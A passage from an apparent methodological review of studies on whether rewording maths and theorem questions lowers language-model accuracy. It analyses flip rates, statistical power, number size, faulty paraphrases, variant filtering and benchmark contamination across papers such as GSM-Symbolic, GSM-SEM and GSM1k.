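Thomas and Thomas also tested the models on 100 harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%. They measured each model's inconsistency on a theorem as √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of wordings it got right, and averaged this over the theorems. The correlation between accuracy and inconsistency was −0.965 on the easier theorems but weakened to −0.415 on the harder ones, where it was not statistically significant (p-value = 0.27). They conclude that accuracy correlates with consistency only at certain levels of difficulty.

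Part of this change comes from how inconsistency is calculated. Inconsistency is highest when a model gets half the wordings right. Accuracy on the easier theorems ranges from 86% to 96%, where inconsistency can only fall as *p* rises, so a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed, as the paper acknowledges. Accuracy on the harder theorems ranges from 38% to 81%, where inconsistency rises and then falls. A model that got 38% of the wordings of every theorem right would have the same inconsistency, 0.49, as one that got 62% right. The weaker correlation is therefore poor evidence that accuracy stops predicting consistency on hard questions.

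The two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent on the harder theorems, but reasoning made no clear difference on the easier ones. These two models could also use up to 4,096 tokens, while the others had only 20, enough for a verdict but not for any working. This difference in token limits matters more on harder theorems.

### Asking the original question again

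Running the original questions again helps against regression to the mean. It also shows how much of a flip rate is due to chance, because any right answer that turns wrong on the repeat has flipped without a change of wording. The table shows the expected results of this control for the three cases in the logistic example, if each answer is an independent random draw.

| Chance of success, original wording | Right answers lost on a repeat | Right answers lost on a rewording | Difference |
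|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | 7.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 84.4% | 4.4 |

Without the repeat, rewording would seem to have made the weakest model lose 84% of its correct answers and the strongest model under 7%. Most of those answers would have been lost even without rewording.

*Compared to What?* (2026) tests how changes to a prompt affect a model's answers to medical questions. As one control, the study ran the unchanged prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, since a real effect should exceed the variation between those runs. Its main control is a paraphrase, which the paper compares to a placebo because it should not affect the answer. In research on paraphrases, the effect of rewording is what is being tested, so repeating the original wording is the more useful control.

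The repeat removes the effect of chance but not of difficulty. The differences in the last column of the table still range from 1.6 to 7.4 points for models that are equally sensitive to rewording. A fair comparison also has to match questions by difficulty. One way is to ask each model every original question many times, group its questions by how often it answers them correctly, and compare models within the same group, such as the questions each model gets right 60% to 80% of the time.

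This control works less well for questions that a model nearly always gets right. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right in all 20 attempts about 36% of the time, so it can have a perfect record despite a real chance of failure. The control also requires random sampling, because repeating the question without it gives no new information.

### Flip rates on GSM8K and MATH-500

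Faghih and colleagues report flip rates for ten open-weight models on two maths benchmarks of different difficulty. They count a flip when a model answers the original question correctly but its most common verdict across the paraphrases is wrong. The table gives conditional flip rates, with the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode switched off.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K flips | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 flips |
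|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2% | 3.2% | 92.5% | 4.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.0% | 2.3% | 96.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 3.5% | 81.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0% | 4.6% | 75.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 3.2% | 90.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9% | 6.9% | 49.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.1% | 7.9% | 80.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.8% | 10.9% | 30.0% | 26.2% |
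| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7% | 16.0% | 58.9% | 23.7% |

The correlation between clean accuracy and flip rate in these figures is −0.99 on GSM8K and −0.92 on MATH-500. For someone choosing a model, this is strong evidence that a higher score means fewer flips.

On GSM8K, models with similar accuracy have similar flip rates. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning mode on all score between 83% and 85%, and their flip rates are 6.9%, 7.9% and 7.6%. Reasoning more than halved Qwen3-0.6B's flip rate, but only to the level of other models with its new accuracy. These results fit the explanation that differences in flip rate come from question difficulty. If models differed much in their sensitivity to wording, their flip rates would differ even at the same accuracy.

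When the GSM8K questions were paraphrased, Llama-3.1-8B got about 54 wrong that it had originally answered correctly, and about 44 right that it had originally answered incorrectly. We would expect gains to offset most of the losses like this if many of the answers were borderline. If paraphrasing had mainly caused errors, the losses should have outnumbered the gains by far more.

All ten models flipped more often on MATH-500, the harder benchmark. The increase was largest for the two Llama models, whose accuracy also fell the most. For the strongest models, the increase comes from very few questions because the study used only about 150 from MATH-500, and gpt-oss-20b's 3.8% flip rate represents just five flips.

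Accuracy predicts robustness to rewording less precisely across benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% on MATH-500 and flipped on 5.6% of its right answers, while Llama-3-8B scored 77.8% on GSM8K and flipped on 10.9%. Qwen may be less sensitive to wording, or most MATH-500 problems may be either easy for it or well beyond its ability, with few in between.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Qwen3-14B answered some wordings of a question correctly and others incorrectly on 17% of GSM8K questions but only 6% of MATH-500 questions, and most of the other open-weight models showed the same pattern. (A second table in the paper implies higher figures for Qwen3-14B, roughly 29% and 10%, but GSM8K's is still the higher of the two.) When a model failed a MATH-500 question, it tended to fail most versions of it.

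Faghih and colleagues call these mixed results "non-determinism", but they do not measure variation between runs. Without random sampling, the mixed results can only come from differences between paraphrases. They never repeated the original questions with random sampling, so they cannot show how many of the flipped answers were already close to failing.

*SCORE* (2025) also suggests that consistency mostly follows accuracy on maths problems. On MATH, the consistency rates of six large open-weight models were all within four percentage points of their accuracy. Llama-3.1 405B, for example, had an accuracy of 71.0% and a consistency rate of 71.1%. On AGIEval's multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 77.0% and its consistency rate was 87.3%. A model can easily repeat the same wrong option on a multiple-choice test, but a maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model is consistent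 on maths mainly when it is right. The consistency rates combine the effects of changing the prompt and changing the random seed, so they do not isolate the effect of rewording.

### Longer problems

Researchers noticed early on that rewording causes errors more easily in complicated problems. *MathAttack* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for a rewording that makes a model answer incorrectly. The program leaves names, numbers, times and places unchanged. It finds the word whose removal most reduces the model's chance of a right answer and tries synonyms for it. If the model still answers correctly, the program moves on to other words. In one case, changing "a class of 50 students" to "a group of 50 students" made ChatGPT answer 40 instead of 25.

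One study tested three small open-weight models and ChatGPT on 307 GSM8K problems and checked every successful rewording by hand. Without worked examples in the prompt, the more accurate models changed their answers less often when questions were reworded.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 18% | 88% |
| Flan-T5-xl | 21% | 83% |
| ChatGLM2 | 54% | 56% |
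| ChatGPT (closed) | 85% | 41% |

The relationship between accuracy and flip rate was less consistent when the prompt included four worked examples. ChatGLM2 scored 65% and flipped on 65% of its right answers, while Flan-T5-xl scored 32% and flipped on 45%.

Zhou and colleagues found that flips were more common in problems with longer text and in those with more numbers. Problems that took three steps to solve also flipped more than those that took two, as the difficulty explanation predicts, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Davinci-003's trouble with three-number problems in the test by Stolfo and colleagues fits the same pattern.

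The evidence covers a narrow range because Zhou's team removed every GSM8K problem with more than three steps. The program also has more words to replace in a longer text, so some of the effect of length may come from extra attempts.

The rewordings transferred from strong models to weak ones but rarely the other way. Those that made ChatGPT fail also made Flan-T5-large fail in 94% of cases where it had originally answered correctly, whereas those that made Flan-T5-large fail worked on ChatGPT only 6% of the time. This is what we would expect if rewording adds difficulty, because a change large enough to make a strong model fail should nearly always make a weak one fail too. Zhou and colleagues used this transfer to build RobustMath, a set of 300 rewordings that had made ChatGPT fail. On these, ChatGLM2's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% and Flan-T5-xl's from 18% to 6%.

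Mathematical training may increase how far a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty without changing how it handles wording. *ArithmAttack* (2025), which tested added noise rather than rewording, found that Mathstral, a version of Mistral with extra mathematical training, was more robust than Mistral to noise in maths problems. Noise also made problems harder to understand in more complex sets such as GSM8K.

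A test can be too hard to show any effect. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found no clear trend when they added typing errors to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of their models scored little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing.

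## Whether measured drops come from the rewording or from noise and altered questions

A drop in accuracy shows that a model is sensitive to rewording only if the drop is larger than chance would produce and the reworded text still asks the same question. Some of the best-known drops fail one or both of these conditions. Noise and altered questions each affect some models more than others, so either can make strong models look more robust, or less robust, than weak ones.

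### The drops in GSM-Symbolic

For *GSM-Symbolic*, a team mostly from Apple picked 100 GSM8K test problems at random and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each. They tested 25 models, 21 of them open-weight, and most of the 25 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. The team hypothesised that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

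They supported this with a significance test that compares the 50 variant scores with the original score. Mathstral, for example, scored 80.0% on the originals and averaged 74.0% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the 50 tests. The standard error of that average is 3.5/√50, or about 0.5 points, so the 6-point gap is about 12 standard errors, which seems to rule out luck.

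But the statistical test treats the 80.0% as exact, although it comes from 100 questions. If new names and numbers made no difference, the original questions would be like a 51st set drawn from the same templates, and scores on such sets have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap is 1.7 times that, and chance would produce one at least as large about 9% of the time. Gemma-2-9b-it's drop of 7.9 points, which is 2.6 times that model's standard deviation, is harder to attribute to chance.

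### How many questions a test needs

A score on 100 questions is also only an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. The table gives the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) for the 100 originals in *GSM-Symbolic*, the 130 in *MathRobust-LV* and the full GSM8K test.

| Score | 100 questions | 130 questions | 1,319 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±4.3 points | ±3.7 | ±1.2 |
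| 80% | ±7.8 | ±6.9 | ±2.2 |
| 50% | ±9.8 | ±8.6 | ±2.7 |

Asking the same questions in both wordings narrows the error on the drop, because each question serves as its own comparison. If *f* answers change from right to wrong and *g* from wrong to right, the drop is (*f* − *g*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*f* + *g* − (*f* − *g*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose a model loses 10 correct answers and gains 5 when 130 questions are reworded. Its accuracy drops by 3.8 points, with a margin of error of ±5.8 points, so the drop may be due to chance even though the model lost twice as many answers as it gained. At that rate of changed answers, a test would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points.

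Thomas and Thomas sampled answers repeatedly to separate reliable flips from random ones. This doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing few questions, because it only adds answers to the same questions. They calculate that a strict accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points with 50 theorems and 6 points with 200.

### A re-evaluation of 20 open-weight models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the *GSM-Symbolic* questions again on 20 of its 21 open-weight models and analysed the results with a more suitable method. The 50 variants of a template are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, since a model that can't do percentages will probably miss every variant of a percentage problem. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic model, which gives each template its own baseline difficulty:

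log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*<sub>*t*</sub>

Here *P* is the chance of a right answer, *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and *u*<sub>*t*</sub> is how much easier or harder template *t* is than average for that language model. The number *b* measures the effect of switching from originals to variants. The regression is called "mixed-effects" because it combines a "fixed" effect, *b*, which is the same for every template, with a "random" effect, *u*<sub>*t*</sub>, which differs between templates.

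To test how much *b* depended on the particular templates, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept all of each template's questions. They fitted the statistical model to this new set and repeated this 2,000 times for each language model. A drop that depends on a few unusual templates will disappear in many of these sets. The p-value is twice the share of sets in which *b* has the less common sign.

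Eight of the 20 models changed significantly, all for the worse. (A simpler analysis that fitted each model only once had flagged two more, but one of those fits was unreliable.)

| Model | Originals | Variants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 7.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 7.9 |
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 7.6 |
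| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 7.0 |

Even this count may be too high. If no model had really changed, 20 tests at the 5% level would still produce one significant result on average by chance. Only Phi-2's result remained significant after Długosz and colleagues applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

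These results don't show that the other 12 models are robust. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. A small general decline seems likely, although the 19 drops are not independent evidence because the models all answered the same questions. The significance cutoff is also arbitrary. Llama-3-8B lost 7.6 points, which counts as significant, while its instruction-tuned version lost 7.1, which does not.

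### Do the eight have lower clean scores?

The eight models averaged 54.9% on the original questions and the other twelve averaged 55.9%, and both groups range from very weak to strong. In this test, a higher score on the original questions did not predict a smaller drop. Across all 20 models, that score had a correlation of +0.08 with points lost and +0.26 with the fall in the odds of a correct answer. Neither is significant, because with 20 models a correlation has to reach about 0.44.

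The test is poor at detecting changes in the strongest models. Phi-3-medium scored 91% on the original questions, and its odds of a right answer fell by an estimated 44%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 87% to a rise of 56%. The interval is wide because the model got all the questions right or all of them wrong on 47 of the 100 templates, and such templates provide almost no information about *b*. Phi-2 had only 16 such templates. The weakest models have the same problem as the strongest. Counting significant drops therefore tends to make models at either end of the scale look more robust than those in the middle.

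Analyzing all 20 models together, with a term that lets the drop depend on clean accuracy, would have tested more directly whether accuracy predicts robustness. Długosz and colleagues analyzed each model separately because they wanted to know whether its accuracy had changed at all.

The rerun also raises doubts about some scores in the original study, which lists identical variant scores for five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For example, it lists both versions of Gemma-7b at 25.6%, which gives the base version a drop of 24 points, compared with 0.3 points in the rerun. Llama-3-8B appears to gain almost 14 points in the original table. Długosz and colleagues suggest that updated model files and small differences in the prompt explain the discrepancies between the two studies, but for these pairs a copying error seems more likely. Any correlation between accuracy and robustness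 calculated from the original table would include several drops that may not exist.

Długosz's team then gave the eight affected models four other prompts, two with reworded worked examples and two that asked for a short Python program. Five of the eight no longer showed a significant change with any of these prompts. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this, since the team retested only the models with significant drops.

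The new prompts often changed the score on the original questions more than the variants had. With reworded examples, Llama-3-8B's score on those questions fell from 55% to 21%, largely because it returned many empty answers. A drop of a few points on variants therefore means little when the choice of examples can lower the score by 34 points.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* mostly changed things other than wording. For six open-weight models, it also reported the effects of changing only the names or only the numbers. "Names" here includes foods and currencies as well as people.

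| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

New names are the only rewording in this table, and five of the six models scored higher with them, though by amounts that could be luck. All the clear losses involve new numbers. (It is odd that Phi-3-medium lost nothing with new numbers and gained with new names, yet lost 6.5 points with both.)

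The new numbers are also larger. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 14 balls. The published template allows only totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it cannot generate the original problem. Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger ones in the variants.

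The Apple team had anticipated this objection. They accepted that the variants had more three-digit answers but argued that current models handle such numbers easily. When they checked the calculations in Gemma-2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference compounds over several steps, so in a four-step problem the chance of getting every calculation right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, assuming independent errors. That would account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop, so the team's defence is partly right for this model.

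To control for number size, Długosz's team scored each question by summing the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, which gives roughly their total number of digits. The bouncy-ball problem scores log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 = 5.1. One of its variants uses 71, 47, 30 and 238, and scores 7.4. They estimated that each extra point cuts Phi-2's odds of a right answer by 24%, so the variant's larger numbers alone would nearly halve its odds.

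They then added this score to the mixed-effects model and estimated the effect of the variants again.

| Model | Fall in odds | Fall after controlling for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 67% | 41% | No |
| Mathstral-7B | 53% | 51% | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9b | 57% | 60% | Yes |
| Phi-2 | 77% | 69% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 55% | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 50% | 34% | No |
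| Gemma-7b-it | 50% | 42% | No |
| Gemma-2b | 58% | 51% | No |

Number size explains a substantial part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral, but rather little for the two Gemma models. Four of the eight drops are no longer significant after adjusting for number size, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that it accounts for half of the remaining cases. That conclusion is too strong, because Gemma-2b's estimated drop hardly changed and its p-value only moved from 0.03 to 0.08.

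The results for Phi-2, which had by far the largest drop, are more convincing. When told to write a Python program to do the arithmetic, Phi-2 scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the variants. Its drop, the only one still significant after correction for multiple tests, therefore seems to come mainly from arithmetic.

Larger numbers hurt models with weak arithmetic most. These are often the weaker models overall, and the accuracy drops of the three lowest scorers among the eight were no longer significant once number size was controlled. A comparison that ignores number size will therefore usually make weak models look more sensitive to wording than they are. Phi-3.5-mini is an exception, since it had the highest clean score of the eight and was also affected. Llama 3 70B also had a high clean score on the English questions of *MGSM-Pro* but lost 26 points when the numbers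 changed.

### Rewordings with the wrong stored answer

New wording can also change what a question asks, even if the numbers stay the same. Thomas and Thomas had GPT-4o reword theorems by changing the connecting phrase, such as replacing "if and only if" with "exactly when". They checked 15 of these rewordings and found that seven were false. In one original theorem, any number that divides both *m* and *n* also divides their sum. GPT-4o changed this to say that a number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides both *m* and *n*, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that answered FALSE were right, but the scoring counted their answers as failures to recognise a true theorem.

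Removing the seven faulty items lowered the average failure rate on this kind of rewording from 22% to about 11%, so about half of the apparent sensitivity to connecting phrases came from errors in the test.

Suppose 4% of the rewordings in a test are faulty and no model gives the stored answer to any of them. A model that would otherwise score 95% loses 3.8 percentage points, while a model that would score 50% loses only 2, because it would have missed half of the faulty items anyway. Faulty items therefore make strong models look more fragile when drops are measured in percentage points.

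Faulty paraphrases make a more accurate model's relative advantage look smaller when models are compared by conditional flip rate, the share of right answers that become wrong after rewording. In the GSM8K results of Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3-14B flipped on 2.5% of its right answers and Qwen3-0.6B on 16.0%, more than six times the rate. If 4% of the paraphrases had been faulty and both models had been marked wrong on all of them, the rates would have been 6.4% and 19.4%, a ratio of about three.

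Some faults in reworded questions lower the scores of only the more knowledgeable models. One theorem states that squaring a real number's absolute value gives the same result as squaring the number itself, but the reworded version didn't specify that the number was real. The statement is false for complex numbers, and a Claude model answered FALSE with a correct counterexample. A model that answered only for real numbers would have said TRUE and been marked correct.

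### When removing bad items changes the ranking

Thomas and Thomas found the faulty rewordings by looking for those that most models got wrong after getting the original right. They applied the same rule to 129 pairs of original and paraphrased questions from MathCheck, an existing benchmark with paraphrases by GPT-4 Turbo. They tested four models, of which only DeepSeek V3 is open-weight. The rule flagged four pairs, and removing them changed the ranking. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

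| Model | Both versions right, of 129 pairs | Both right, of 125 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | 120 | 120 |

GPT-4o fell from second place to last because it had given the stored answer on three of the four flagged pairs, which the other models had missed. Thomas and Thomas present this as evidence that bad paraphrases had inflated its score. But the four models were only one pair apart before the audit, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither ranking was good evidence of which model was better.

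The four paraphrases may not all have been faulty, either. In one, "0.5 hours" a day became "30 minutes", and every model multiplied by 30 without converting the units. If the paraphrase still gave the rate per hour, the question was sound and the models made a real mistake. A vote among models can't distinguish a faulty rewording from a sound one that is hard for most models. Removing a sound but hard item takes credit away from the model that solved it, usually a stronger one.

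When Thomas and Thomas read a sample of pairs themselves, they found four other flawed paraphrases that the rule had missed. In one, "four times as old" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The models still gave the stored answer, so the flaw didn't lower their scores, but it would lower the score of a model that answered according to the strict meaning.

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the *GSM-Symbolic* templates also have faults. In one variant, a man catches six cod, but the text gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last. The question asks how much he will earn by selling them all, which can't be calculated without the other three weights. The template allowed the number of fish to vary when it should have been fixed.

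### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The largest losses in *GSM-Symbolic* come from added clauses, which are not rewordings but have a similar problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The stored answer is 190, which includes the five small kiwis, but some models subtracted them. On questions with such clauses, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 18.0% and GPT-4o's from 95.2% to 63.1%.

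A rerun from March 2026 suggests that much of this loss comes from ambiguity. The Apple team had not released these questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses in the same style. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. With all the clauses included, three closed models lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study. On the 117 alone, they lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus judged more leniently, keeping 36% of the clauses, but the losses on those were also indistinguishable from zero.

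The rerun tested only GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is unclear whether Phi-3-mini would recover similarly. With 117 questions, the margin of error on a score of 95% is about 4 points, so the test could miss a small real loss. The filter may also have tended to keep clauses that are easy to ignore, such as a discount for buying 50 items when the customer buys fewer.

Ambiguous clauses seem to have reduced the accuracy of strong and weak models by a similar proportion in the original study. Gemma-2-27b-it fell from 89.7% to 30.0%, Phi-2 from 56.0% to 11.2% and Gemma-7b-it from 29.3% to 8.7%, so each lost between two thirds and four fifths of its accuracy. In percentage points, however, the strongest model lost nearly three times as much as the weakest, so ranking them by points lost would make the strongest look the most fragile.

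### Filters that keep the variants models fail

Test designers can also produce large drops by choosing which variants to keep. For *GSM-SEM*, Singh and colleagues had language models rewrite the same 100 GSM8K problems with new stories but the same numbers and answers. They tested 14 models and settings, including three open-weight Llama models. Human reviewers checked every variant, so few should have a wrong stored answer.

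Before the main test, three other models (Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) attempted each variant. A variant stayed in if at least one model got it wrong. If all three got it right, it stayed in only if its similarity to the original fell within a chosen range. Similarity was scored from 0 to 1, based on how many words the two texts share. Singh and colleagues reasoned that variants all three models solve are probably too easy or too close to the original.

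| Similarity range for variants that all three models solved | Variants kept | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 685 | 2.3 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 498 | 2.8 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 386 | 3.3 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 300 | 4.0 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 199 | 5.9 |
| None kept | 111 | 12.0 |

The average drop is five times larger in the last row than in the first, although the rewriting method is the same throughout. The last row includes only variants that at least one of the three models had failed. The 14 tested models probably share some of those weaknesses, so they do worse on these variants too. If every variant counted equally, the 574 variants missing from the last row would have an average drop of about 0.4 points. This estimate is rough because the published averages give each original problem equal weight. The paper's headline figure, a relative fall in accuracy of about 28%, comes from applying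 the strictest filter to variants that also had other changes, such as new numbers.

The comparison is unfair because the original questions didn't have to pass this filter. In any large set of questions, reworded or not, the ones that at least one of three good models gets wrong will be harder than average. Applying the same filter to ordinary second versions of the questions would show how much of the 12 points comes from selection alone.

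The filter also changes how the open-weight models compare. Without it, Llama 3.1 405B lost 4.8 points, while Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout each lost 1.4. With the strictest filter, all three Llama models lost between 12.4 and 13.5 points and looked about equally fragile. Variants that at least one of the three filtering models failed are likely to be borderline for models of similar ability, because a much stronger model would solve most of them and a much weaker one would often have failed the original question too. The filter therefore exaggerates the fragility of models about as capable as the filtering models.

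Some variants also change more than the wording. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun spends all but 11 of his 1,100 dollars. In another, Priya starts with the same amount and has 1% of it left, and the prices are in cents. The answer is the same, but the second version also requires the solver to work out the percentage and convert the units. Singh and colleagues note that this version is often harder, as expected given the extra steps.

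Plain paraphrases of the same problems, tested for comparison, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and by 0.5 to 2.2 points for the three Llama models. Reviewers had first removed 14 of the 500 paraphrases because they changed the problem. If those had stayed in, a model at 90% accuracy that failed all 14 would have lost another 2.5 points, about twice the average loss from paraphrasing.

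### Rewordings that make a question easier

Rewording can also raise a model's score. Grok 3, a model from xAI, scored 1.0 point higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. Five of the 29 open-weight models in *MathRobust-LV* scored higher on reworded questions, as did five of the six models in *GSM-Symbolic* that were tested on questions with new names. Most of these gains are small enough to be chance, but some individual rewordings are clearly easier than the originals.

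In an example from Singh and colleagues, Watson works ten hours a day, five days a week, for 10 dollars an hour, with a weekly bonus of 300 dollars. The original question asks how much he earned in April. The stored answer assumes four weeks, but April has 30 days, so a careful solver might count a couple of extra working days. Models that missed the original question because of this ambiguity got it right when a variant mentioned "the 4 weeks of the month".

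Language models write most of the paraphrases in these studies, and Romanou and colleagues suspected in *Brittlebench* that this may make the questions easier to read. A test that uses only such paraphrases could underestimate how much accuracy a model loses when a student words a question badly.

Easier wording raises scores near 50% the most. In the logistic model from the previous section, lowering every question's difficulty by 0.3 raises a score of 50% to 57.4%, but a score of 95% only to 96.2%. If a set of rewordings is slightly easier than the originals, a middling model can appear more robust than a strong one because it had more borderline questions.

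Most sets probably contain both easier and harder rewordings, and an average can hide both. Researchers can tell them apart by reporting each rewording's results separately, across several models. A rewording that raises nearly every model's score has made the question easier, while one that lowers nearly every score is either harder or faulty, and a person has to read it to tell which.

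## Whether training on benchmark questions inflates the clean score

A model can also lose accuracy on reworded questions because its original score overstated its ability. This can happen when benchmark questions, or near copies of them, were in its training data (contamination).

### How memorised questions raise a score

Suppose two models can each work out the answers to 70% of a benchmark's questions, however they are worded. One has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the questions, but can recall them only from the original wording. It could already solve 70% of that tenth, so memorisation adds the other 30% of it, or 3 points on the whole benchmark. Its clean accuracy is 73%, and rewording lowers it to 70%. The other model scores 70% on both versions.

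In general, if a model can solve a share *s* of the questions unaided and has memorised a share *m*, then

clean accuracy = *s* + *m*(1 − *s*)

and rewording costs it *m*(1 − *s*). The table shows the effect of memorising a tenth of the test.

| Questions solved without memory | Clean accuracy | Points lost when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 6 |
| 70% | 73% | 3 |
| 90% | 91% | 1 |

Contamination can distort the link between accuracy and robustness in either direction. If every model has memorised the same share of the test, the weaker ones lose more accuracy when the questions are reworded, so accuracy appears to predict robustness well. If equally able models have memorised different shares, those that memorised the most will have both the highest clean scores and the largest drops.

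The formula assumes that rewording a question removes all the benefit of having memorized it. A light paraphrase may still be close enough to the original to trigger recall, and then the drop in accuracy understates how inflated the clean score is.

Contamination is one possible reason most models did worse on paraphrases of older benchmarks in the study by Lunardi and colleagues, and on the GSM8K variants in *GSM-Symbolic*. To test for it, researchers need questions the models cannot have seen.

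### New questions in the style of GSM8K

In 2024, Scale AI commissioned such a set, called GSM1k. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded problems with conflicting answers. It also matched the size of the answers to GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

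The GSM1k problems seem to be no harder than the GSM8K problems. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes.

These are some of the results for open-weight models.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
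| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.9% | 47.6% | 4.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on the benchmark. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly, while the leading closed models of the time scored almost the same on both.

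A small gap does not prove that a strong model's training data was clean. By the formula above, Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have had to memorise 20% of GSM8K to produce its 6.2-point gap. The 70-billion-parameter version would have had to memorise 14% to produce a gap of only 1.4 points, because it could already solve most of the questions.

Across the 47 open-weight models in the published results, the correlation between GSM8K score and gap is +0.38, so higher scorers tended to have larger gaps. Among the 23 models that scored above 50%, the correlation is −0.26, which could easily be chance. As in *MathRobust-LV*, high scorers appear to be at a disadvantage only when weak models are included.

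To see whether leaked questions caused the gaps, the team measured how readily each model would generate the text of the GSM8K test. For a question made up of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the measure is

(1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it, and *c* is the number of characters. Models that found the test text more predictable tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.03. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link much stronger than the analysis supports.)

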